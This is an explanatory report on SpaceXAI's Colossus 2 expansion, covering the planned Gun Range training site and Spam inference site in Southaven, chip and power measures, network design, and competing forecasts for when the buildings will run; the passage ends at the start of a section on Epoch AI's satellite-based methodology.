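# SpaceX's Colossus 2 expansion: the Gun Range and Spam data centers

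## What Colossus 2 is and how its size is measured

Colossus 2 is a group of AI data centers on the border between Memphis, Tennessee, and Southaven, Mississippi. It belongs to SpaceXAI, the artificial intelligence arm of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. On 31 October 2026 Musk announced two more sites, Gun Range and Spam, both in Southaven. Together they are meant to hold about 420,000 Nvidia GB300 chips and to be running by the end of 2026. Musk expects the whole complex to contain about 1.2 million chips by then, according to the Russian trade report *Spam и Gun Range* (ServerNews, 2026).

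### From a factory in Memphis to a stock offering

Musk founded xAI, the company that became SpaceXAI, in 2023. Its main product is the chatbot Grok. In 2024 the company took over an empty Electrolux appliance factory in southwest Memphis and turned it into the data center now known as Colossus 1. Fortune (2024) reported that it started up over the Labor Day weekend with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, more than any other single AI cluster at the time. Musk said it took 122 days to build. About 92 days later the company had roughly doubled the number of chips, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*. The company kept the industrial shell and filled it with standard liquid-cooled server cabinets, which made the design easy to repeat in another building.

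That other building was a warehouse of about a million square feet on Tulane Road, in the Whitehaven district of Memphis, about eight miles from Colossus 1. The company bought it and two neighboring parcels for $79.9 million. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, a profile of the sites, dates the purchase to 26 February 2025, while ServerNews dates it to March.

According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its 2026 stock offering, the warehouse's first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 chips took 91 days to bring online, and a second cluster of 110,000 GB300 chips took 64. SpaceX was then working on an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements, roughly dates these steps in *Colossus 2*. It matches the first cluster to an image from 19 October 2025, and dates the second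 to April 2026 and the expansion to mid-June. ServerNews reports that the site did not start until January 2026, around the time Musk claimed a full gigawatt for it. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* (2026) reports that dozens of temporary gas turbines power the expansion.

SpaceX completed its takeover of xAI on 2 February 2026, while the chips were being installed, and sold shares to the public on 12 June. In its prospectus, SpaceX expected to raise about $74.4 billion after costs and listed more AI computing infrastructure as the first use for the money. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's capital expenditure was $18.4 billion in the second quarter, including $15.8 billion on AI.

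SpaceX had also begun leasing computing capacity to other companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes directly with Grok, agreed in May 2026 to use all of Colossus 1. Measured AI puts the full contract at roughly 325,000 chips across Colossus 1 and 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Google and the startup Reflection AI signed leases in June. A delay in new buildings can therefore affect SpaceX's customers as well as its own models.

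### The three earlier buildings

Before Gun Range and Spam, Colossus 2 consisted of three buildings. Strebig (2026) lists their addresses in *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap*, and ServerNews gives the number of chips planned for each building.

| Building | Address | State | Structure | Planned chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macrohard | 5420 Tulane Road, Memphis | Tennessee | Converted warehouse, about 1 million sq ft | 330,000 |
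| Macroharder (also MACROHARDRR) | 2400 Stateline Road, Southaven | Mississippi | Former GXO Logistics warehouse, about 810,000 sq ft | 220,000 |
| Minihard | 5414 Tulane Road, Memphis | Tennessee | New construction | 220,000 |

All three are within half a mile of one another, but Baxtel's *xAI*, an entry in a data center directory, lists Spam as 0.65 miles from Macrohard and Gun Range as 1.23 miles from it.

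A figure for "Colossus 2" may cover one building or several, because sources use the name differently. Strebig and Measured AI use it for the Tulane Road warehouse alone, and Measured AI calls Macroharder "Colossus 3". Epoch AI and ServerNews count the buildings together. Even matching totals can cover different buildings. The planned chips in the table add up to 770,000, and Measured AI also gives roughly 770,000 for the "Colossus cluster", but its total includes Colossus 1 and leaves out Minihard.

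The planned number of chips also doesn't show how many are working. In late September 2026 Musk said that Colossus 2 was running 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s, according to 凤凰网's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026). The total, 550,000, matches the number planned for Macrohard and Macroharder. Most likely, Macrohard holds the 110,000 older GB200s and 220,000 GB300s, and Macroharder holds only GB300s. In early September, Strebig still listed Macroharder as under construction. Both accounts could be true if SpaceXAI switched on chips in one part of the building while crews were finishing another, but neither shows how much of the building was working.

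### Chips, racks and two kinds of work

The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. AI models consist mostly of such calculations. Nvidia's H100 is from an older generation. The GB200 and GB300 are from the next one, Blackwell, and the GB300 is the newer of the two.

Engineers mount GPUs in racks, which are cabinets that also hold ordinary processors, memory, cabling and pipes for liquid cooling. A GB200 or GB300 rack contains 72 GPUs and draws about 130 kilowatts, according to Measured AI. Fast links inside the rack let all 72 GPUs work almost as one processor, compared with groups of only eight in the H100 generation. The first cluster at Colossus 2, with 110,000 GPUs, would fill a little over 1,500 racks.

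The figure "110,000 GB200s" is ambiguous. Strictly, a GB200 is a "superchip" that joins two GPUs to one ordinary processor, so the phrase could mean 220,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that industry sources usually mean single GPUs when they give such numbers, and the cluster's power supports that reading. SpaceX gives 210 megawatts for the first cluster, or about 1.9 kilowatts for each of 110,000 GPUs. That is close to the 1.8 kilowatts per GPU in a 72-GPU rack that uses 130 kilowatts. With 220,000 GPUs, each would have less than one kilowatt, about half of what it needs in the rack.

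SpaceXAI intends to use Gun Range for training and Spam for inference. Training produces a model by repeating the same steps many times. The chips process batches of text or other data, calculate how each of the model's internal numbers (its parameters) should change, combine their results, and start again with the updated numbers. A slow connection or a failed group of chips can delay the rest, so developers want as many chips as possible close together on one fast network.

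Inference is the use of a finished model, for example to answer a question. The parameters no longer change, and small groups of chips can handle separate requests. A building used for inference therefore depends much less on its neighbors than one used for training, and its owner can start using it in stages. The same hardware can usually do both training and inference. SpaceXAI built Colossus 1 to train Grok, but Anthropic planned to use it for inference. When xAI announced the lease, it said Anthropic planned to increase capacity for paying Claude subscribers.

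### Megawatts of what?

Companies often give the size of a data center in megawatts or gigawatts, because electricity limits how many chips it can run. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, enough for around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's introduction to its data center database. But a megawatt figure can refer to different parts of the same site.

The narrowest measure is the power of the GPUs alone. Server power adds the other components inside the servers, such as ordinary processors and memory. IT power adds the computing equipment outside the servers, mainly network switches and management machines. Total site power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI estimates that, in a data center at full load, server power is 1.53 times GPU power, IT power is 1.14 times server power, and total site power is 1.4 times IT power. By these estimates, each watt of GPU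 power requires about 2.4 watts at the site.

SpaceX's prospectus uses the term "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean server power. For the first cluster the calculation runs as follows.

| Measure | First Colossus 2 cluster | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | about 110,000 GB200s | SpaceX |
| GPU power | about 137 MW | 210 MW ÷ 1.53 |
| Server power | about 210 MW | SpaceX |
| IT power | 239 MW | Epoch AI, 210 MW × 1.14 |
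| Total site power | about 335 MW | 239 MW × 1.4 |
| Computing speed | 278,000 H100-equivalents | Epoch AI |

The last step, converting IT power to total site power, is the least certain. Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 is an average from other data centers, and cooling systems differ considerably in efficiency. Across Epoch AI's database, total site power is 20% to 50% above IT power, which would put the first cluster at about 287 to 359 megawatts.

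These differences are large enough to change the meaning of an announcement. In January 2026, the Mississippi governor's office presented the Macroharder project in *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven* (2026). It said the building would bring the company's computing power to "nearly 2 gigawatts" but did not specify the measure. At SpaceX's own ratio for its second cluster, about two kilowatts per GB300, two gigawatts would run a million chips if it meant server power, but only about 630,000 if it meant total site power.

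Measured AI lists Macrohard at about 350,000 chips and 450 megawatts of IT power, or less than 1.3 kilowatts per chip. That is too little for a GB200 or GB300 server. The 450 megawatts fit the 220,000 chips of the first two clusters much better, so the chip and power figures probably describe different stages of the building.

Nameplate capacity is the rated capacity of installed equipment, which can exceed what the equipment is using. Fortune (2026) reported from SpaceX's earnings that the company ended June 2026 with 1.4 gigawatts of "compute capacity", up from 400 megawatts a year earlier. This is best read as a nameplate figure. SpaceX's prospectus had given about 1.0 gigawatt of compute power for Colossus 1 and 2 together. Epoch AI's estimates for mid-June total roughly 1.29 gigawatts of IT power, made up of 946 megawatts at Colossus 2 and 340 megawatts at the older site (Epoch AI, *Colossus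 1*). New chips account for some of the difference between 1.0 and 1.4 gigawatts, and the change of measure may account for some of the rest. None of these figures is metered electricity use. Epoch AI estimates that the data centers it tracks consume 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

### Counting computing speed

A site's power is a poor measure of how much computing it can do, because newer chips do more with each watt. A simple count of chips is also a poor measure, because a GB300 is faster than an H100. Epoch AI therefore converts different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total speed. It multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed of each and divides by the speed of one H100, which is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 8-bit number format common in training. A GB200 equals about 2.5 H100s,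 so 110,000 GB200s equal 278,000 H100s.

Colossus 1 has up to 230,000 chips, most of them H100s. It has an estimated computing capacity of 276,000 H100-equivalents and uses 340 megawatts of IT power. The first cluster at Colossus 2 matches that capacity with fewer than half the chips and about 30% less power.

Epoch AI counts each GB200 or GB300 that SpaceXAI adds to Colossus 2 as 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the total does not reflect any advantage the GB300 has outside 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI chose the 8-bit format with training in mind and notes that inference is more likely to use smaller, 4-bit numbers. H100-equivalents are therefore a better guide to what Gun Range could add than to how many users Spam could serve. They also measure theoretical peak speed, which real workloads seldom reach.

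## The two sites and what is being built on them

Musk announced Gun Range and Spam in a post on X. Gun Range would get 220,000 GB300s for training, and Spam about 200,000 for inference. He wrote that Gun Range was "tracking to be operational by end of November" and that Spam would follow in December (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*). Both names come from the sites' earlier uses. Southaven's police and firefighters trained at the Gun Range site, and the Spam site has a warehouse that stored the canned meat.

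Musk had given most of these numbers five weeks earlier, without naming any buildings. In late September he expected 220,000 GB300s to come online the following week, another 220,000 in November and, with luck, 220,000 more in late December, according to 钛媒体's *马斯克豪言：SpaceX数据中心GPU数量到年底翻一倍*. The November batch is the same size as Gun Range. Spam replaces the December batch and has about 20,000 fewer chips. The first batch was presumably for Minihard, since the chips already running by then would fill Macrohard and Macroharder.

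The table gives combined totals for the five buildings. It also gives rack counts, which are each chip count divided by 72, the number of GPUs in a rack, and rounded up.

| Building | Planned chips | Racks |
|---|---|---|
| Macrohard | 330,000 | 4,584 |
| Macroharder | 220,000 | 3,056 |
| Minihard | 220,000 | 3,056 |
| Gun Range | 220,000 | 3,056 |
| Spam | about 200,000 | 2,778 |
| Total | 1,190,000 | 16,530 |

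The total of 1.19 million matches Musk's "about 1.2 million". His September numbers, 550,000 plus three batches of 220,000, add up to 1.21 million. Both totals are sums of planned numbers, and SpaceXAI can reach them by the end of December only if it fills Minihard as well as the two new sites.

### Gun Range

Gun Range is at 8425 Tulane Road in Southaven, directly across from SpaceXAI's gas power plant on Stanton Road. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) projects that construction will take about four months. The three analysts work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers.

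Strebig reports from city documents that Southaven gave its 51-acre site to MZX Tech LLC, a SpaceXAI affiliate, in exchange for 69 acres along Swinnea Road and $40 million for new facilities. The 69 acres surround 20 acres that the city already owned, giving it 89 contiguous acres for a new police and fire training center. Mayor Darren Musselwhite called the old center functional but "not ideal", and the deal "an unprecedented private investment in public safety facilities", according to Desoto County News' *Southaven to relocate police, fire training center in land-swap deal*. SpaceXAI also described the $40 million as an investment meant "to help strengthen the local emergency response systems", in Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI says its working on training center for Southaven first responders* (2026).

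The money was also part of the price of the land, and comes to about $784,000 for each of the 51 acres, not counting the 69 acres the city received. SpaceXAI paid about the same per acre for the Macrohard property, which Baxtel puts at 100 acres, but that price included the warehouse. At Gun Range, the company has to construct its own buildings. The location probably explains much of the price, since the site faces the power plant and is little more than a mile from Macrohard. Alderman Charlie Hoots told Strebig that the company "made an offer the city couldn't really refuse."

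On 1 September 2026, the mayor and Board of Aldermen passed one resolution to combine two parcels of land and another to approve the design of a "data storage warehouse". Whitney Choat-Cook, the city's planning director, said it would be roughly 660,000 square feet. The planning commission had already approved the site plans unanimously. The same agenda included a small retail building and a restaurant, according to Desoto County News' *Southaven mayor, board review budget, development projects, and community updates*. During the mayor's report, officials said that the city was working with acoustical engineers on noise and that SpaceXAI was preparing a public relations campaign about its data centers.

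Hoots was the only alderman to vote against the design. He complained that "a lot of stuff is going on and nothing is finished". He was also unhappy that the state had given SpaceXAI until July 2027 to remove its temporary gas turbines.

The zoning rules gave the board little reason to refuse. Southaven allows storage warehouses in industrial zones, and Strebig reports that the ordinance counts "data storage" as storage, which lets in data centers. The rule therefore treats Gun Range like a warehouse, although its racks alone could draw about 400 megawatts. Venard Asongayi, the planning director of neighboring Olive Branch, criticized this kind of wording in both Southaven's and Memphis's codes because a data center's needs can be very different from those of a typical warehouse. Olive Branch had passed its own restrictions on data centers two weeks before the Southaven vote. Hoots wanted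 an ordinance too and said that without one "we don't have any control of it". Hoots was right about the zoning, but the city owned the land at this site and could have declined the swap.

Accounts of the project's size differ. Strebig gives 51 acres and describes a single facility. ServerNews, citing the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics, gives 22.6 hectares (about 56 acres) and describes two single-story buildings. The resolution to combine two parcels may explain the five-acre difference, if one source counted only the former city land and the other counted both parcels.

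The number of buildings matters more, because it affects how many chips could fit. If the 660,000 square feet cover the whole project, Gun Range has 216 square feet of floor, including aisles and equipment rooms, for each of its 3,056 racks. Macrohard has 218, based on about a million square feet and 4,584 racks. The close match suggests that 660,000 square feet is the combined area of both buildings and is enough for all 220,000 chips. If each building were that large, Gun Range would have twice as much space per rack as Macrohard.

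Buildings of that size would cover about 15 acres, less than a third of the plot. SpaceXAI will need much of the rest for outdoor equipment. At Macrohard, Epoch AI saw a battery facility and 121 air-cooled chillers in satellite images in September 2025, before the first cluster was running. By April 2026, SpaceXAI had also completed one large array of cooling fans and half of another.

### Spam

ServerNews describes Spam as a single-story warehouse on a plot of 21.4 hectares (about 53 acres). SpaceXAI is converting the warehouse into a data center, as it did with the warehouses at Macrohard and Macroharder.

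Much less information is public about Spam. ServerNews doesn't give the warehouse's address, seller, price or floor area, and Baxtel's entry for Macrohard lists only Spam's distance from it. Without the floor area, the planned 200,000 chips are hard to check. At Gun Range's 216 square feet per rack, Spam's 2,778 racks would need about 600,000 square feet. That is plausible for a distribution warehouse, since Macroharder's warehouse has 810,000 square feet, and it would cover only about a quarter of the plot.

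Almost all the information about Spam's size, purpose and opening date comes from Musk. Before his post, Harress's outlet, the Mississippi Independent, had tried to check the plans with the company, the state's environmental regulator and eight city officials. None of them had provided answers when Harress's article came out on 5 November. A city official had publicly described the Gun Range building two months earlier.

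Sources disagree somewhat about what the building used to be. Harress calls it a Spam "meat manufacturing plant" that the data center will "eventually replace", while Musk and ServerNews both describe a place where Spam was stored. Storage is more likely, because a warehouse is mostly open floor, whereas a builder would have to strip cold rooms, floor drains and processing machinery out of a meat plant. Harress's "eventually" also fits poorly with a plan to start running chips in December.

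Strebig counted Gun Range as SpaceXAI's second data center in Southaven and its fifth in the area, so Spam would be its third in Southaven and sixth in the area. Harress expects the "broader Southaven development" to include six data centers, which is correct only if it also covers Memphis.

### Why training takes more fiber than inference

SpaceXAI plans to put the same kind of chip in both buildings. The main difference is the network between the racks. The training building needs an 800-gigabit link for every chip and enough fiber to use all those links at once, while the inference building needs less than half as much fiber.

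Each GPU in a GB300 rack can send about 900 gigabytes per second over the copper cables and switches that connect it to the other 71 GPUs in the rack. Its network card sends data outside the rack at 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second, one ninth of that speed. Engineers therefore try to divide the work so that most data moves between GPUs in the same rack. When a GPU uses both connections fully, 90% of its traffic stays in the rack.

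In training, the other 10% is hard to avoid. A simplified example is a model with one trillion parameters, with a complete copy on each rack at Gun Range. Developers usually divide large models in more complicated ways, but the exchange between copies works on the same principle.

1. Each rack receives different text. Each of its 72 chips holds about 14 billion of the parameters, and the chips constantly pass intermediate results to one another as the text moves through the model. This traffic stays inside the rack.
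2. Each chip works out a correction for every parameter it holds. At two bytes per correction, that makes about 28 gigabytes.
3. The other 3,055 racks have worked out different corrections, because they read different text. Each chip must average its own corrections with those of the chips that hold the same parameters in the other racks. In the usual method, the chips first add up the corrections piece by piece and then pass the finished averages around. Each chip therefore sends its 28 gigabytes roughly twice, or 56 gigabytes in all.
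4. The chips update their parameters and begin again with new text.

The third step runs over the fiber. At 100 gigabytes per second it takes almost 0.6 seconds.

Whether that is fast enough depends on how long the chips take to calculate. If the whole building processes 60 million tokens (words or parts of words) in each round, each rack handles about 20,000. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so each rack has to do 6 × 10¹² × 20,000 = 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. Its 72 chips have a combined peak of about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ 8-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the calculation takes about 0.8 seconds. The chips can send finished corrections while still calculating others, so most of the 0.6 seconds need not add to the round. With a 400-gigabit link, the exchange would take 1.1 seconds, longer than the calculation, and all 220,000 chips would wait for part of every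 round.

A larger batch would give the chips more to calculate between exchanges, so slower links would be enough. But developers can't enlarge the batch indefinitely, because beyond some size the extra text in each round improves the model less and less.

The network needs more than one link per chip because no switch has 220,000 ports, so engineers arrange switches in layers. The bottom layer connects to the racks, the middle layer connects the bottom switches, and the top layer connects the middle ones. For every chip to send at full speed to any part of the building, each layer needs as much capacity as the one below it. A three-layer network therefore needs three 800-gigabit links per chip: one from the chip to the bottom layer, one from the bottom to the middle, and one from the middle to the top. Gun Range would need about 660,000 of these links.

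Inference produces no corrections for the racks to average. A finished model with a trillion parameters takes up about half a terabyte in 4-bit numbers. A GB300 rack has about 20 terabytes of GPU memory, so one rack can hold the whole model with plenty of space left for users' conversations. Its chips exchange intermediate results for every token, just as in training, but they can do so inside the rack. The data entering and leaving the rack is mainly text. Even if a rack produced a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, it would send out only about four megabytes per second, while a single chip's network card can send 100,000 megabytes per second.

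Some heavier traffic remains. Operators often use one group of chips to process a user's prompt and another to generate the answer. The first group must send the second its intermediate results, which can reach several gigabytes for a long document. SpaceXAI also has to copy each new model to every rack. A brief delay in these transfers slows one user's answer or a model update, but doesn't hold up the rest of the building.

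An inference building can therefore save fiber in the upper layers. If Spam had one full link from each chip to the bottom layer, a quarter of that capacity between the bottom and middle layers, and a sixteenth between the middle and top, each chip would account for 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 links, or about 1.3 instead of 3. This would take 44% as much fiber per chip without slowing the chips' own links. The fractions are only illustrative, but they would give Spam about 260,000 links, compared with 660,000 at Gun Range. Slower links to the chips would reduce the fiber further.

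The saving makes Spam less flexible than Gun Range. SpaceXAI could switch Gun Range to inference without changing the cables, though much of the network would then be idle. At Spam it could train smaller models on groups of nearby racks, but it would have to add fiber before running a training job across the whole building.

The same constraint would apply if SpaceXAI wanted to train one model across Gun Range and Macrohard. Connecting all of Gun Range's chips at full speed would require another 220,000 links between the two buildings, so it would be more practical to lay fewer and have the buildings exchange corrections less often. The 1.23 miles between them would hardly matter, since light travels that far through fiber in about 10 microseconds.

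## SpaceX's case that both buildings will run by the end of 2026

The main argument for Musk's schedule is how quickly SpaceXAI has built before. It turned a factory and then a warehouse into working data centers within months, and it is using much the same method at Gun Range and Spam. SemiAnalysis, which sells data on data centers to investors and the industry, makes this argument in more detail than Musk does. Knuhtsen and colleagues think SpaceX may be the fastest data center builder in the world, and in early November they counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction across its sites.

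### How the method saves time

A data center needs a building, electricity, cooling and chips, and each can take months or years to arrange. If a developer works on them at the same time instead of one after another, the project takes only as long as the slowest job. SpaceXAI overlaps as many jobs as it can and looks for shortcuts on the slow ones.

Using an existing warehouse saves time at Spam. It already has a floor, a roof and road access, so crews can start installing pipes and cables soon after the purchase. Gun Range had no such building, and SpaceXAI is putting up single-story shells there, each little more than a concrete slab, a frame, walls and a roof. The racks weigh more than a ton each, but they stand on the slab, so the builders don't need strong upper floors. Crews can also fit out one end of a long building while others finish the far end.

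Macrohard shows how much the jobs can overlap. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) dates the purchase of the warehouse to 7 March 2025. A post by Musk showed racks inside in July. The paper counts 119 chillers outside on 22 August, enough to cool about 200 megawatts, or roughly 110,000 GB200s. Its image of the site shows no substation or turbines, because the company was installing the power supply at the same time in Southaven, across the state line.

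Getting electricity is often the slowest part of building a data center, because a utility can need years to build the lines and substations for a customer that wants hundreds of megawatts. SpaceXAI instead acquired a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven in mid-2025 and brought in gas turbines, many of them from the rental company Solaris Energy Infrastructure. Mississippi regulators allowed the company to run the turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. New power lines connected the plant to Macrohard, where the company installed Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized batteries.

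The plant grew from 27 turbines with about 495 megawatts in February 2026 to 69 with more than 1,200 megawatts in July, according to *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026). Gun Range is across the road from these turbines, so its connection to them can be short.

Knuhtsen and colleagues say approvingly that construction now moves so fast that SpaceX often finds the power supply "mid-flight". But finding power during construction also means that SpaceXAI could finish a building and then have to wait for electricity.

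Finally, repetition saves time. SpaceXAI can order the same racks, pumps and electrical equipment for each building, and crews learn from the previous one. At Macrohard, the second 110,000 chips took 30% less time to bring online than the first. Gun Range has almost the same floor space per rack as Macrohard, which suggests that the company is reusing the layout too.

### Build times so far

The table compares SemiAnalysis's build times for four projects. The power figure for Gun Range is an estimate of IT power, based on SpaceX's ratio of about two kilowatts per GB300 plus Epoch AI's 14% for networking and other equipment.

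| Project | Starting point | Build time | Capacity | Capacity per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Empty factory | 122 days | 300 MW | 75 MW |
| Macrohard, first phase | Warehouse | about 6 months | 200 MW | 33 MW |
| Minihard | Empty land | about 5 months | 450–500 MW | 90–100 MW |
| Gun Range | Cleared land | about 4 months (projected) | about 500 MW | 125 MW |

Even the slowest of these builds was fast for the industry. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported in 2025 that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI needed 15 months to build what xAI built at Macrohard in six. Minihard was Musk's first data center on empty land, and in August 2026 Ontiveros and colleagues expected the next one to go better. Finishing Gun Range in four months would be a modest improvement on Minihard's five.

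However, the times don't all cover the same stages. The six months at Macrohard run from the purchase of the warehouse to the installation of the chillers. The five months at Minihard start in March 2026, when the structure started going up, so they leave out preparing the ground.

Whether the four-month projection supports Musk on Gun Range depends on when the count starts. Southaven's aldermen approved the design on 1 September, and four months from then is 1 January 2027. The structure probably began to rise later. Knuhtsen and colleagues say they told clients on 14 September, "before a single datahall went vertical", about more than two gigawatts of new sites at Colossus 2 and at SpaceX's Starbase campus in Texas. Four months from that date is mid-January. The projection fits Musk's end-of-year promise only if the count starts in August, with early work on the site. None of these starting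 dates fits the original date of late November.

Spam could be quicker because its shell already exists. At the pace of Macrohard's first phase, though, SpaceXAI would need six months to complete less than half of Spam's planned capacity. To meet the December date, the company would need to have become several times faster at conversions or to have started work on the warehouse well before Musk announced it.

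### Finding enough workers

In early October SpaceX asked its staff for volunteers to help build the data centers in Memphis and Southaven, in an email that Business Insider obtained. SpaceX offered 20% on top of base salary or hourly pay, a possible bonus tied to the program's success, and paid travel, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). Volunteers had to commit to at least six weeks on site, so someone who arrived in mid-October would have stayed at least until the end of November, when Gun Range was due.

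The company made a similar offer in 2022, when it gave raises of 10% to 25% to employees who moved temporarily to the launch site of its Starship rocket, according to 金融界's *SpaceX为孟菲斯数据中心建设招募志愿者，参与员工可获20%额外津贴* (2026). It has also put a former Starship executive on the Memphis project.

SpaceX has a strong financial reason to pay extra. An employee on $120,000 a year would receive about $2,800 for six weeks at the 20% premium, so a thousand volunteers would cost $2.8 million before bonuses. At the rate Anthropic pays for its leased chips, the 420,000 chips in Gun Range and Spam would be worth about $1.6 billion a month, so opening an hour and a quarter earlier would cover the $2.8 million. SpaceX intends to use Gun Range for training, so not all of this would be rent, but a delay would still deprive it of computing time worth that much.

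Volunteers can't do all the work. In the email, SpaceX asked for people who could "remove blockers as we bring more supercomputers online" and treated construction experience as a plus, so it was mainly looking for coordinators. It still needs electricians, welders and pipefitters, who are scarce across the United States. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, has estimated that the country is short of nearly half a million construction workers (Ma, 2026, *Welders vs. rocket scientists?*). SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said on 5 December that skilled tradespeople at its data centers earn more than starting engineers.

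SpaceXAI is trying to buy hundreds of homes near its Southaven sites, partly to house construction workers and partly to settle complaints about noise, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Mayor Musselwhite said the housing was for incoming employees, as reported in EconoTimes' *MZX Tech Home Offers Tie Southaven Buyouts to Noise-Claim Release* (2026). Sellers must agree not to sue the company over noise from its power plant, according to a letter to residents cited in Ireland's *xAI Looks to Buy Out Southaven Residents Who Agree Not to Sue* (2026).

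The purchases began too late to help much with Gun Range. County property records showed that SpaceXAI's affiliate bought three homes in October (Royer, 2026, *3 homes, several acres in Southaven sold to SpaceXAI affiliate*). They might house a dozen or two workers. The program makes more sense as preparation for further construction in 2027.

### Rocket engineers and recent forecasts

Musk is also confident because SpaceX's engineers are used to harder problems. On the company's earnings call on 4 August, he called data centers a "trivial problem" compared with rockets. He likened SpaceX entering the business to the New York Yankees "playing a Little League team", according to Sataua (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors*. He said that a rocket "desperately wants" to blow itself apart and that his engineers spend every flight preventing it.

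Some of that experience should carry over. Rocket engineers work with pumps, valves, high-pressure pipes and heat, and a liquid-cooled data center has plenty of each. They are also used to changing a design while building it. But a late transformer or a shortage of electricians can delay a data center no matter how good its engineers are. Musk sounded less sure in September, when he said bringing computing online quickly at large scale was extremely difficult, according to 凤凰网.

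The company's financial forecasts provide firmer support. In August SpaceX told investors that it expected to pass two gigawatts of nameplate capacity by the end of the year. On 20 October its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, raised the forecast to between 2.5 and 3 gigawatts, according to EconoTimes. He expected nearly two gigawatts by the end of October, up from 1.7 a month earlier.

The range closely matches the capacity SpaceX would reach with one or both planned buildings. Gun Range would add about 0.5 gigawatts of IT power and Spam about 0.46, taking SpaceX from two gigawatts to 2.5 with Gun Range alone and just under 3 with both. SpaceX could therefore meet Johnsen's low figure even if Spam slipped into 2027, though it would miss Musk's public schedule. To reach even the low figure, SpaceX would have to add 0.8 gigawatts in the fourth quarter, compared with 0.3 in the third.

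Musk repeated the claim in different terms on 6 December, when he posted on X that Colossus 2 would roughly double within about 30 days from a quoted figure of 1,246 megawatts. The 550,000 chips he had described as running in September would use about 1,240 megawatts of IT power at the same ratios. If the quoted figure measures the IT power of those chips, it leaves out Minihard's 220,000 chips.

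Gun Range and Spam alone would then raise the total by 77%, to about 2,200 megawatts. Adding Minihard would bring the increase to 117%, for a total of about 2,700 megawatts. "Roughly double" could describe either, so it's unclear from the post which buildings Musk expected to have running. Thirty days from 6 December is also 5 January, which gives SpaceXAI a few days beyond the end of the year.

### What the schedule takes for granted

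Musk's dates depend on the chips arriving on time. Gun Range and Spam need 5,834 racks in total. If none had arrived when Musk announced the buildings on 31 October, SpaceXAI would have to receive and install about 96 a day to finish by New Year's Eve. It may well have had many in storage, but Musk gave no number. On the August call he said SpaceX would receive "a very significant percentage" of Nvidia's GPUs in 2027. He also said it would build on Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, so these remarks don't show that enough Blackwell GB300s were on their way to Southaven.

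Technicians then have to commission the racks, which means testing the installed equipment and getting it to work as a system. They flush the cooling pipes and check them for leaks, switch on the electrical equipment in stages, and run the chips hard to find the ones that fail early. At Gun Range they also have to test the network. If it has about 660,000 fiber links and one in a thousand is faulty, they must find and fix about 660.

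SpaceX's fastest reported time for bringing 110,000 chips online is 64 days. Gun Range has twice as many chips, but separate crews could work on each half at the same time. Even at that pace, both crews would have had to start by 27 September to finish by the end of November, or by 28 October to finish by the end of December. Less than two weeks before 27 September, SemiAnalysis reported that no data hall had yet gone up. A start by 28 October is possible if crews moved racks into finished parts of the building while construction continued, as they seem to have done at Macrohard.

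Minihard's timeline suggests a longer gap between construction and computing. Five months from March 2026 is August, but in late September Musk still expected the next 220,000 chips, presumably Minihard's, to start the following week. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues noted in 2025 that GPUs start working some time after a data center is ready for them. SemiAnalysis's four months for Gun Range covers only construction, and the chips could take several more weeks to start.

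Much also depends on what Musk means by "operational". An inference building can open in stages, so SpaceXAI could fairly call Spam operational in December with most of the floor still empty. Gun Range could also start with a smaller training job, but SpaceXAI is building it for very large ones.

The hardest test is keeping a full building running for weeks. In training, thousands of chips pause and restart at almost the same moment, so their power draw can swing sharply, and the turbines and batteries have to match it. A December opening would also make cooling look easier than it is, because chillers reject heat more easily into cold air. Gas turbines also produce more power in cold air, so the first full test of the chillers and turbines would come in a Mississippi summer.

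## Epoch AI's case for early 2027 and a smaller load

Musk said on 6 December that the site's 1,246 megawatts, an estimate by Epoch AI, would roughly double. Epoch AI itself forecasts a smaller and later increase. It expects Gun Range to start in early February 2027 and Spam in early March. Together they would add 530 megawatts of IT power, an increase of 43%.

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute, founded in 2021, that makes its data available for free. It launched its data center database in November 2025, and a year later the database covered 99 sites. Epoch estimates that these sites hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. According to TechSpot, Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch, said that industry insiders have plenty of private data about such sites but most other people don't.

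### From chillers to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and a data center has to remove that heat as fast as the chips produce it. The cooling equipment therefore limits how much computing a building can do. Most of this equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI buys existing high-resolution images or orders new ones, and fills the gaps with free, coarser images from the Sentinel-2 satellites. At some sites, including Colossus 2, it also uses drone images, which can help identify equipment and show when a building starts running.

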